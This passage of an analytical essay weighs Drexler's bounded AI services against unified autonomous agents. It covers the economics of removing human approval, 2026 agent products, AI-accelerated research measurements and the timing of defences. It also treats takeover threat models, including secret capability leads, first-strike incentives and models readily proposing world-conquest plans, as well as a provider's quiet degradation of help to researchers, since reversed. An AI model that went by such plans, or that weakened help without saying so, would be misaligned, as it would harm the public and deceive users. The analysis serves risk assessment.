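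Gwern's economic argument is that human approval takes time, and takes up a growing share of the total as everything else gets faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time that each decision takes, speeding up the rest can make the process at most

1/*h*

times as fast. Suppose the publisher's software needs a minute to calculate a new price and the owner needs a minute to approve it. Then *h* is one half, and even instant calculation would only double the pace. Now suppose that better software needs one second. The owner's minute makes up nearly all of the 61 seconds, and removing the owner would make the process 61 times as fast. Better AI therefore raises the cost of keeping a person involved. Gwern adds that a company might even accept an agent with worse judgment if it were much faster or cheaper.

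High-frequency trading firms already let programs trade without human approval. The programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, so a firm could not make a profit if people had to approve each trade. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, before staff could find the fault. Gwern finds such a disaster unsurprising, given how little human oversight a trading firm can have while staying profitable.

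People can also keep giving approval after it has stopped being a useful check. Drivers who always follow satellite directions become less able to notice a bad route. The US Air Force had trouble hiring enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading existing pilots to approve decisions without properly checking them. Customers also usually want a result, and advice is only a way to get it. Gwern accepts that laws, odd situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

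### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose its own data, decide how much computation to use on each part of a problem, redesign its own network and run experiments. If developers give an image classifier 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn to answer "dog" every time. A classifier that can add more cat photos to its training data will do better.

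A program that chooses which prices to test can need far fewer trials than one that tries them at random. Suppose every school will buy a chemistry book up to the same price limit, somewhere between €0 and €128. Finding that limit to within a euro takes roughly 128 random trials. A program that chooses its prices can start at €64, see whether schools buy, and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only seven trials, because 2⁷ = 128. In general, finding the limit to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) trials instead of about 1/ε. Real schools differ from one another and change their minds, so the reduction would be smaller for a real publisher.

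For some tasks, passive data is almost useless. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to predict human players' moves, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman only by playing against itself.

Gwern concludes that the best agent can always match the best tool, given enough data to learn when not to act, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. Gwern also admits that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. These drawbacks matter because customers compare the products for sale at a given price, which do not include the best agent that could be built.

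### Services that choose and learn

Hardly any of these choices require a unified agent. A program that picks training photos acts only within a collection of photos. A program that searches for better network designs is a development service, and Drexler's account of recursive improvement includes many such services. A commenter on Gwern's essay who worked in high-frequency trading similarly said that picking training examples is very far from full autonomy. The commenter thought trading programs were among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but said that firms tightly restrict what these programs can do.

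Gwern's economic argument is a strong objection to requiring people to approve every action. But Drexler never proposed that requirement, and his services include self-driving cars, which act without such approval. The argument is a much weaker reason to give one system broad goals that last for years.

McCluskey gave the example of a trading firm, which could tell an AI system to maximize the firm's long-term returns and let it learn as it trades. In a safer arrangement, people and AI systems would do all the learning and settle the strategy before deployment, while they had time to think. The trading program would then react to patterns in numbers, with no goals concerning the companies or people behind them, and a separate development process would produce the next version. McCluskey expected this arrangement to earn about as much in most cases.

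McCluskey also doubted that customers should want what Gwern called "a money pump spitting cash at us", because an AI system might choose one that resembled Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, or Bernard Madoff's fraud. McCluskey admitted to probably being capable of that mistake when less experienced, so other customers will presumably make it too.

The publisher could treat prices in the same way. Every Monday the owner would use a forecasting service to set a pricing rule and a permitted range, and the software would apply the rule thousands of times before the next Monday. This works as long as the week turns out roughly as expected. If a rival goes bankrupt on Tuesday, a system that can revise its strategy immediately would respond six days sooner. That could be worth a lot of money to a trader, but probably not to a textbook publisher whose customers buy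 once a year.

### What general models changed

Drexler wrote his report before one model could translate, program and plan. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett argued that the report had neglected such models, known as foundation models. He expected savings from sharing one model among many services, and he also expected the industry to become concentrated. A developer that trained with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. Most services would also be built on the same few models and could inherit their faults.

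In 2019, broad ability looked like an expensive extra that the publisher would buy only if it needed an agent. Now broad ability is included whether the publisher orders an agent or a set of services, so an agent can be worth ordering even if it is only slightly more useful than the services.

In his 2023 post on language models, Drexler answers that generality makes specialization easier, and that a general model fitted to one role is cheaper, more reliable and better at the job. The post also bears on Gwern's argument that passive learners must fall behind. Language models are a serious counterexample, because they learned a great deal about the world by predicting text that people had already written, with little learning from their own actions. However, developers have since relied on further training to make the models good at acting.

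A model without goals can still play a character who has them. Gwern thought the danger of a tool that plans like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 imitated agents well. Drexler wrote that, with the right prompt, a language model can readily propose plans for world conquest. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of task-focused agents. He listed inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and "bragging rights" among the bad reasons for building one. But he thought people would probably build such agents anyway, so his claim about value had become more a judgment about what people have good reason to want than a forecast of what they will order.

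Drexler's later essays develop this judgment. In "Orchestrating Intelligence", from June 2025, he wrote that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". On this view, a system that manages the publishing house is one more component, and calls on a forecaster or translator when it needs one. The coordinator that worried Ngo also fits this description. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects knowledge to move out of models' parameters and into separate stores that people can update. Small services could then draw on as much knowledge as a large general model, which would restore some of their appeal.

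In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traces people's intuitions about intelligence to having known only intelligences that evolved biologically. AI has a different origin, so it need not have an animal's drives. This is a reason to doubt that a service will become an agent by itself, but it has little bearing on demand for unified agents, because a system with no goals of its own can still pursue the publisher's goals for ten years.

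### What people signed up for in 2026

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States on September 8. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes a product for tasks ranging from sending an email to setting up a new business. Meta said that once Muse has a goal, it helps the user make a plan and "then advances the work on its own". It can fill out forms and negotiate for the user. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

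OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. Each Dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). At first, individuals needed a subscription starting at $100 a month. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The company told Ortiz that more efficient models had made this possible (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

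The number of accounts overstates how much people use these products. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). That would be about 2.5 million people. Muse is also free, so its popularity is weak evidence of what people would pay.

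There is less evidence about business demand. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that Dots became available by default to large organizations on November 18, unless an administrator opts out. This shows what OpenAI hopes its customers will want, but not how many of their employees use a Dot or for what.

Both companies advertise their agents' ability to act without being asked. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. It also finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks whether the store will match the price. Ortiz, who had rarely found agents helpful, opened the Dots tab one day and began to receive useful observations without giving further instructions.

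The limits apply mainly to actions with consequences. The Dot starts the refund request only after the user approves. According to Keverenge, when a Dot does research on its own initiative, it uses tools that can read information but not change it. Users can also write rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. A Dot always leaves password changes to the user. The user approves every purchase and can watch, redirect or stop the work at any time.

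A Dot falls between a bounded service and a unified agent. It has broad abilities, acts without a new request, and can take on duties that never end. OpenAI suggests, for example, having a Dot help start a small business and then "keep looking for leads as your business grows", which is part of what the publisher wanted from its second order. But a Dot cannot spend money by itself, and most people give it a collection of errands rather than a single aim to maximize. A translator also lacks the authority the publisher's agent had, but only a Dot could make use of it. OpenAI chose to restrict purchases, and it already lets users decide much of what a Dot may do alone. Dropping the remaining approvals would bring a Dot much closer to a unified agent without any advance in AI.

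Suppliers might want unified agents more than their customers do. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Every request for approval gives a buyer a chance to reconsider, so a company that earns money on each sale has a reason to ask less often. It also has a reason to be careful, because a few expensive mistakes could drive users away. Сизов adds that Meta is planning a version in which even Meta cannot view users' content. That would protect privacy but leave more of the supervision to the user.

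### Whether one agent works better than a team

Companies would have a commercial reason to prefer services if several specialized systems did better work than one general system. Many earlier tests of this were inconclusive because the teams of systems used more computing power than the single system. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces as it reasons. On questions that required connecting several facts, single agents matched or beat the teams across three families of models.

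Their explanation uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If one agent summarizes a contract for another, the summary may leave out an important clause, but it cannot contain more information about the contract than the contract itself does. Teams of agents become competitive with a single agent when that agent makes poor use of the material it is given, or when the team gets more computing power.

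*PACE* (2026), a November analysis, pools hundreds of comparisons. The teams were behind on average whatever the single agent's method:

| What the single agent did | Comparisons | Team's average lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one direct answer | 358 | −3.2 |
| Produced several answers to choose from or combine | 360 | −5.1 |
| Used the same amount of thinking or number of rounds as the team | 114 | −1.2 |

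The results varied widely around these averages. Teams were ahead in 37% of the comparisons in the top row, and one group of researchers supplied half of the comparisons in that row. If every study counts equally, the gap there shrinks to one point. The results also depended on the number of thinking tokens. In Tran and Kiela's results, teams led by 7.7 points with only 100 thinking tokens, which cut the single agent's reasoning short. With 500 or more, the single agent led by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

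The type of task may matter more than average performance across tasks. *PACE* cites research in which teams did better at looking up financial information, where members can search at the same time, and worse at software and planning, where each step depends on the one before. The publisher has both kinds of work. A team could study the textbook markets of ten countries in parallel, but it might do badly at drawing up a ten-year plan.

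*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team that has separate planning and executing roles, allowing both the same number of model calls. Automated tuning raised the single agent's score by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2. If the two designs were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 80% of the time. The team never beat the single agent by more than one task in any category. When the researchers gave the team two to three times as much computing power, the two designs tied at 73.9%.

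These results give builders a modest reason to prefer one system, mostly because it is simpler. Like the earlier comparisons, they covered only bounded tasks. Drexler could even welcome a near tie. If using separate planning and executing services lowered performance by only a point or two, the publisher could keep them separate so that someone can inspect the plan before it is executed. But the publisher would have to care about inspection, because the separation would not bring enough other benefits to justify it.

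### Convenience, competition and ambition

The people who might order a unified agent have different motives, and better services do not affect them all equally.

Most users of Muse or Dots presumably want to spend less time on bills, bookings and email. If a service handles these and asks one question a week, eliminating that question would benefit the user very little. Drexler's premise is most convincing here, because these users want help and good services can provide most of it.

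A company under competitive pressure will want an agent if its rivals gain from dropping supervision, whatever its own managers prefer. The trading example and the close results for teams suggest that this gain is often small, at least where people can settle the strategy beforehand. It is larger where events move faster than people can respond, above all in war. In a May 2025 essay, Drexler argued that uncertainty about military AI favors stability through cooperation over an attempt to win an arms race, but governments might not agree. Even where services are good enough, a manager who wrongly believes that a rival's agent is better may still order one.

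Better services do not weaken the desire for power or for an artificial mind. Dai's would-be conqueror wants an advantage over everyone else, which a service that everyone can buy does not provide. As for an artificial mind, Drexler noted in 2023 that research groups still aspired to build unified superintelligent agents even as they warned about them.

It would not take many people with such motives. Suppose that one in a million of Muse's 10 million account holders wanted to build an agent for one of these reasons, and that they made up their minds independently. The expected number would be ten, and the chance of at least one would be

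1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995%.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and most of the ten people would lack the skill, the money or a capable enough model to build a unified agent. But the rest could still build one, even though nearly all the other customers were happy with services.

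## Whether the services path delays agents or speeds them up, and whether defences come first

If a few people will order a unified agent whatever else is for sale, it matters a lot when they can get one. Companies building services such as translators and price forecasters put less effort into agents, which is the delay one commenter on Shah's summary hoped for. But services that do AI research speed up all AI research, including the research that leads to agents. Simple arithmetic gives the speed-up needed to cancel the delay.

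### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a capable unified agent is ten years of work away at today's pace. If developers concentrate on agents, the first one arrives in year 10. If they put half their effort into services instead, they complete only two years' worth of agent work in the first four years, leaving eight. In year 4 the services become good enough to take over much of AI research.

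If the services make research five times as fast, the half of the effort that still goes into agents completes 2.5 years' worth of work each year. The remaining eight years of work then take 3.2 years, and the agent arrives in year 7.2, almost three years early. If the services only double the speed of research, the doubling just offsets the halved effort, so the same work takes eight years and the agent arrives in year 12.

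As in Dai's argument, let *S* be the date when very capable services arrive and *A* the date of the first dangerous agent. Let *W* be the years of work an agent needs at today's pace, *f* the share of effort that still goes into agents, and *m* the factor by which services speed up research. Then

*A* = *S* + (*W* − *fS*) / (*fm*).

The two effects cancel when *A* equals *W*, which happens at

*m* = (*W* − *fS*) / (*f*(*W* − *S*)).

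With the figures above, that is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. Any larger speed-up brings the agent forward. The result depends heavily on how much effort services really draw away:

| Share of effort still going into agents | Years of work left in year 4 | Speed-up that cancels the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 7 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 1.2 |

The bottom row is probably closest to the present industry, since services and agents now use the same general models. If services divert only a tenth of the effort, a 20% speed-up is enough to cancel the delay.

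People can be at least as well prepared for an agent that arrives earlier. In the fivefold case, the agent comes in year 7.2, after the world has had very capable services for 3.2 years. If developers had gone straight for an agent, it might have arrived in year 10 as the first system of its kind, when defenders had nothing comparable. Drexler could accept the earlier date if people used the 3.2 years well.

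### What the calculation leaves out

A constant speed-up is unrealistic, because better services would help build even better ones. If research is only twice as fast in year 4 but its speed then doubles every year, the agent arrives in year 6.7, earlier than with a constant fivefold speed-up.

Services cannot speed up some of the work. To find out how an agent behaves over a year of running a business, developers have to let it run for a year or trust a simulation. If two of the eight remaining years of work are like this, those two still take four years at half effort. With a fivefold speed-up of everything else, the agent arrives in year 10.4, slightly later than if nobody had built services. Even if services made everything else instantaneous, the agent would not arrive before year 8.

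The calculation also assumes that the division of effort stays fixed. If developers made their money on services for four years and then turned entirely to agents, a speed-up of only 1.3 times would cancel the delay. The calculation further assumes that the amount of work needed to build an agent is known. Building one might require an idea that nobody has had yet, and AI systems have so far been poor at inventing new training methods.

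Researchers also need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas, and services that propose a hundred times as many ideas don't increase the supply of chips a hundredfold. How much this slows research is now partly an empirical question, since AI already does much of the work at the largest developers.

### What the measurements measure

The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

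METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

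Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. One of its indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

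Google DeepMind reached a different result in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This was an opinion given in an interview, while the October report gave the finding of a formal assessment. The two may not conflict, because AI can do a lot of useful work on a model without raising the rate at which models improve, and a lab can release models more often with smaller improvements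 in each.

| Who | What the figure measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, against the previous 19 months | 1.9 |
| METR | The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, August | The company's own public estimate for its research | Below 2 |
| Google, October | AI research and development from start to finish | None that was significant |
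| Anthropic staff | Informal reports of how much more they get done with internal models | About 12 |

The last figure comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It is much larger because it describes people's work, while the others describe model progress, which also depends on chips.

None of these numbers is exactly the *m* in the calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work such as running a publishing house. The figure also includes causes other than AI, which METR guessed accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Simply taking 80% of the extra speed implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

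That is well above 1.2 and well below 2.7. So on METR's estimate, today's AI would speed up the arrival of agents if services divert a tenth of the effort, and delay it if they divert half. On Google's finding, there is no speed-up yet to offset the delay. The services in my illustration would do much more of the research than today's AI does, so the speed-up would probably be larger by the time they exist.

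### Faster researchers and scarce chips

Cotra argues that to double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers far more than twice as fast. Developers improve models both by using more computing power and by finding methods that achieve the same result with less. Researchers contribute only the methods. If better methods have to account for the whole increase, they must improve two to three times as fast as they do now.

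Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

progress in methods = labour^0.5 × experimental computing power^0.5.

If the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. She compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and calls the estimate very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but informal reports of one's own productivity are weak evidence.

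Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about chips. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Doubling progress would take 3.5 times the labour with a fixed supply of chips, but only twice the labour if the company also doubles its chips. Once he allows for such purchases, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

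Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about the chips researchers use to try out ideas, so both claims could be right. On his account, AI would still indirectly cause some of the rest of the acceleration, because it made the extra chips worth buying.

Who benefits from a research service depends on whether labour or chips limit progress. If labour does, anyone who can hire the service gains a great deal. If chips do, most of the gain goes to the companies that already own them, and an enthusiast with a subscription can plan many experiments but lacks the chips to run them.

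Cotra warns that if the acceleration in AI development compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. A shortage of chips or good ideas could still slow it down, but it would be risky to count on either. If Cotra's extrapolation were right, defenders would have months to build the defences Drexler described.

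### How abilities spread

Other organizations usually gain an ability soon after the first one does. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this by the falling cost of training. Chips deliver more computing power per dollar every year, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so training a model to any given level becomes cheaper. More developers can then afford that level, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The developers with the most money also use the savings to reach levels that nobody had reached before, which is the performance effect.

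For example, suppose a model costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. In three years it costs $12.5 million, and many more companies can afford one. A leader that still spends $100 million then gets eight times as much useful computing power as it does now. Its competitors also get eight times as much for the same money they spend now, so the leader keeps its relative advantage in resources while more organizations have a model as good as today's best.

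The value of that advantage depends on the job. If a cheap system already translates chemistry books without errors, a publisher has no reason to pay for an expensive one. But in a contest, such as trading or breaking into computers, the stronger side can still win however good the weaker side has become.

This supports part of Drexler's view. When services make AI development cheaper, an agent that only a large company can build at first comes within reach of a small group a few years later. By then the large companies should have something better, and defenders who can use it would have tools at least as good as the agent. But falling training costs are only the slowest way for abilities to spread. Pilz and colleagues also consider access through online services, the release of model parameters and industrial espionage, which let people use a model without training one.

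Open-weight models give the clearest indication of how fast this happens. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is over a year old, and the gap varies by ability, but in late 2026 the best open-weight models were still only months behind. A developer that uses a new model internally before selling it has a somewhat longer lead than a comparison of public releases suggests.

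The lag matters even if no open-weight model can yet run a business alone. If a closed model someday makes a good unified agent but its developer won't let customers use it as one, they might need to wait only a few months for an open-weight equivalent.

### How much time defenders have to spare

With *D* for the time that defences take to build, as in Dai's argument, the time to spare is

(*A* − *S*) − *D*.

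A negative margin means the agent arrives before the defences are ready. In the illustration, defences that take three years would be ready two or three months before the agent if research sped up fivefold, and five years before it if research only doubled in speed.

Nobody can observe these dates for unified agents, but software security is a smaller case in which all three parts already exist. The service is AI that finds flaws in programs, the counterpart of the dangerous agent is an attacker with equally good AI, and the defence is a corrected program that people have installed.

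AI developers have tried to lengthen the first interval by letting defenders use a new model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software, but not to the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nearly all of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the programme.

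Other head starts have been shorter. Google announced a new model on September 30, named cyber defence as one of its main uses and said it would be available soon (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, in a second announcement with the same title (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). If the chosen users in Fairwind, Google's trusted-access programme, began work on the day of the first announcement, they had a head start of 13 days.

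### From a known flaw to an installed patch

Thirteen days is long enough to find many software flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). AI tools have made finding flaws faster and cheaper, so companies have to issue more emergency patches.

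A patch protects only the computers that run it, and their owners may put off installing it because they have other work. Suppose the publisher sells its books through a website written in PHP, a widely used programming language, and is told to install an update in the busiest week before the school year. The publisher has one part-time technician. If the update breaks the site, the publisher will certainly lose that week's sales, whereas a break-in may never happen, so the technician waits until September.

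With invented figures, the effect of AI on the whole process might be:

| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 60 | 1 |
| Write and test a patch | 20 | 5 |
| Install it nearly everywhere | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 66 |

AI makes finding the flaw 60 times as fast, but the whole defence still takes almost half as long as before. If attackers get the same AI after 13 days, they have it 53 days before the defence is complete. If they must wait 90 days for an open-weight model, the defenders finish 24 days before that.

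Attackers may not need to wait, because they can compare the program before and after a patch to work out where the flaw was, then attack the computers that still have it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a Google study which found that criminals now use language models and agents for this. In the table's example, an attacker who needed one day to analyze the patch could begin attacking on the seventh day, with most of the installation still to come. The defenders' head start in finding flaws would therefore end when they published the first fix.

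Installing security patches in a hurry can itself cause outages. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, and the urgent updates that followed caused limited outages. In mid-November, the US National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified messages. The agency said this happened during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, after which some systems did "not come back up". The same week, the security company Calif said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, and the US government urged organizations to install the fix.

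Most of the outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration in those days are poor evidence of the same problem, though they drew attention to it. The government had no indication that they were connected. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said that AI agents were not the cause. Experts who spoke to The Straits Times considered the surge in patches a major cause of some recent outages, and warned that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. An official tied only the NSA's case directly to the patching.

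The record is mixed for Drexler's plan. Defenders found the PHP and Java flaws and issued fixes, and nobody linked the November outages to an attack. At least for the narrow job of finding flaws, protective services did not lag years behind threatening ones, which Dai had feared might happen. But Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them, which fits Dai's forecast better.

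Software defences are also relatively easy to deploy. A company can send a patch around the world in minutes, while the sensors, inspections and enforcement that Drexler describes would need factories, staff and government agreement. If defenders struggle to install software within two months, building a physical defence in three years looks optimistic. But a government that feared a takeover might move faster than a publisher that fears losing a week's sales.

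Each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to race attackers to find and fix flaws again with every release. Mathematically proven software could end this race for the programs it covers, but someone would first have to replace the old programs, and some organisations are slow to install even a patch.

### A leader with a private advance

Everything so far assumes that defenders get new AI at about the same time as attackers or sooner. One critic of Drexler's talk imagined a case in which the United States invents much better hardware for neural networks and keeps it secret. Its researchers could then develop stronger AI than anyone else's, and other countries would lack the machines to run it even if the software leaked. Drexler had argued in the talk that a planner would advise against world conquest because the intended victims would have capable AI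 of their own. The planner might advise differently if one country had made a large enough advance in secret.

At the measured speed-ups, such a gap could grow from a modest beginning. If two developers start level and one progresses at twice the old pace while the other stays at the old pace, after three years the first has made six years' worth of progress and the second three. The second would need another three years to catch up to where the first is now. If the true difference is the factor of 1.4 that METR found with all developers included, the gap after three years is a little over one year's worth of progress at the old pace.

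Diffusion works against this, since rivals can copy published methods, hire away staff and study released models. A leader can slow it by keeping its best methods and models to itself. Anthropic, for example, removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

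A private lead can also make preparation possible. A leader two years ahead could spend that time finding flaws, designing sensors and helping others install defences before a reckless developer had comparable AI. If it published everything, it would lose that lead, and attackers and defenders would start at the same time. Drexler's plan therefore benefits from a leader that is far ahead, but offers little protection if that leader, or an agent it builds, is the threat.

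Equal abilities would not guarantee stability either. If every government learned from its AI services that whoever attacked first would win, each would have a reason to attack before the others did. Drexler's defences are meant to remove that advantage, but until they are complete, a government that learns of a rival's private advance might decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

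## What a provider of development services could refuse or restrict

Defences that take years to install are of little use against an agent that takes days to build, so it matters whether suppliers could refuse to build the agent. A company that runs a development service can intervene when a customer opens an account, when the customer places an order, when the service assembles the system, and when the finished system starts operating.

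A provider of development services has to find out what a system is for before it can design one, so it will already have asked many of the questions needed to screen requests.

### Who may have an account

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the models. Anthropic may suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its rules. For some models, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also allow it to keep and review everything a customer sends and receives, even if it had promised not to store that customer's data. A publisher using one of these models would have to accept that Anthropic could keep and review its unpublished manuscripts.

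Identity checks can keep out people a provider has already banned, and they make it easier to trace an agent that does harm. They would not stop the publisher, a real company with a bank account and a clean record, which would only have to spend an hour or two on paperwork. People without the right documents, or in countries the provider doesn't serve, would lose access.

A crude rule can burden ordinary customers far more. On June 12, 2026, the White House issued a directive to ban foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic paused both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American. The pause particularly frustrated security companies, which lost a defensive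 tool at a time when AI was changing how they find and fix software flaws.

Staged access is more selective. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that month but kept Mythos restricted because of its hacking ability. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organizations received an earlier preview. This approach works for hacking because a fairly small group, such as the maintainers of widely used software, clearly needs the ability. Agents have no comparable group, since almost any business could give a good reason for wanting one.

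### Which orders to accept

The large providers already restrict what would-be competitors can build with their services. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval. OpenAI forbids them to use its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. An older version of its terms, *Business terms* (2023), allowed customers to build models intended mainly to categorize, classify or organize data. This exception depended on the new model's purpose, which a provider would also have to consider if it wanted to screen out dangerous agents.

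But these rules guard against threats to the provider's business, which are different from dangers to the public. If the publisher trained a small translation model on Claude's answers and sold it, the publisher might well break Anthropic's rule, even though the model would be harmless. The same rule would not cover an unsupervised agent that runs a publishing house, because that agent does not compete with Anthropic.

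Anthropic came closer to restricting AI development itself when it released Fable 5. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, that it had made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop the most advanced language models. The restriction applied to pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training), the systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

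At first, Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. It could alter the model's instructions, adjust its internal activity while it ran, or add a small amount of extra training, and the user would get worse help. AI researchers objected strongly. Dent (2026), *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported the company's reversal on June 11, two days after the date of the system card. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the company as saying, "We're changing Fable 5's safeguards for frontier LLM development to make them visible." A researcher who unknowingly gets weakened help may publish a wrong result instead of appealing or going elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal.

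The restriction would hardly hinder anyone who wanted an agent. It covers work on new general models, which few customers could afford to attempt. Writing an agent's harness is ordinary programming, and Anthropic did not restrict most coding work.

### Telling one order from another

A provider could decide to refuse orders for harnesses too, but it would then turn away a great many harmless customers. Suppose the publisher places a third order, for an agent that answers complaints from schools. The agent has to read email, look up deliveries, remember earlier complaints and send small refunds, all day and without a new request each time. It needs much the same code and training as an agent that runs the whole business:

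| | Translator | Complaints agent | Agent that runs the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the use of tools | A little | Yes | Yes |
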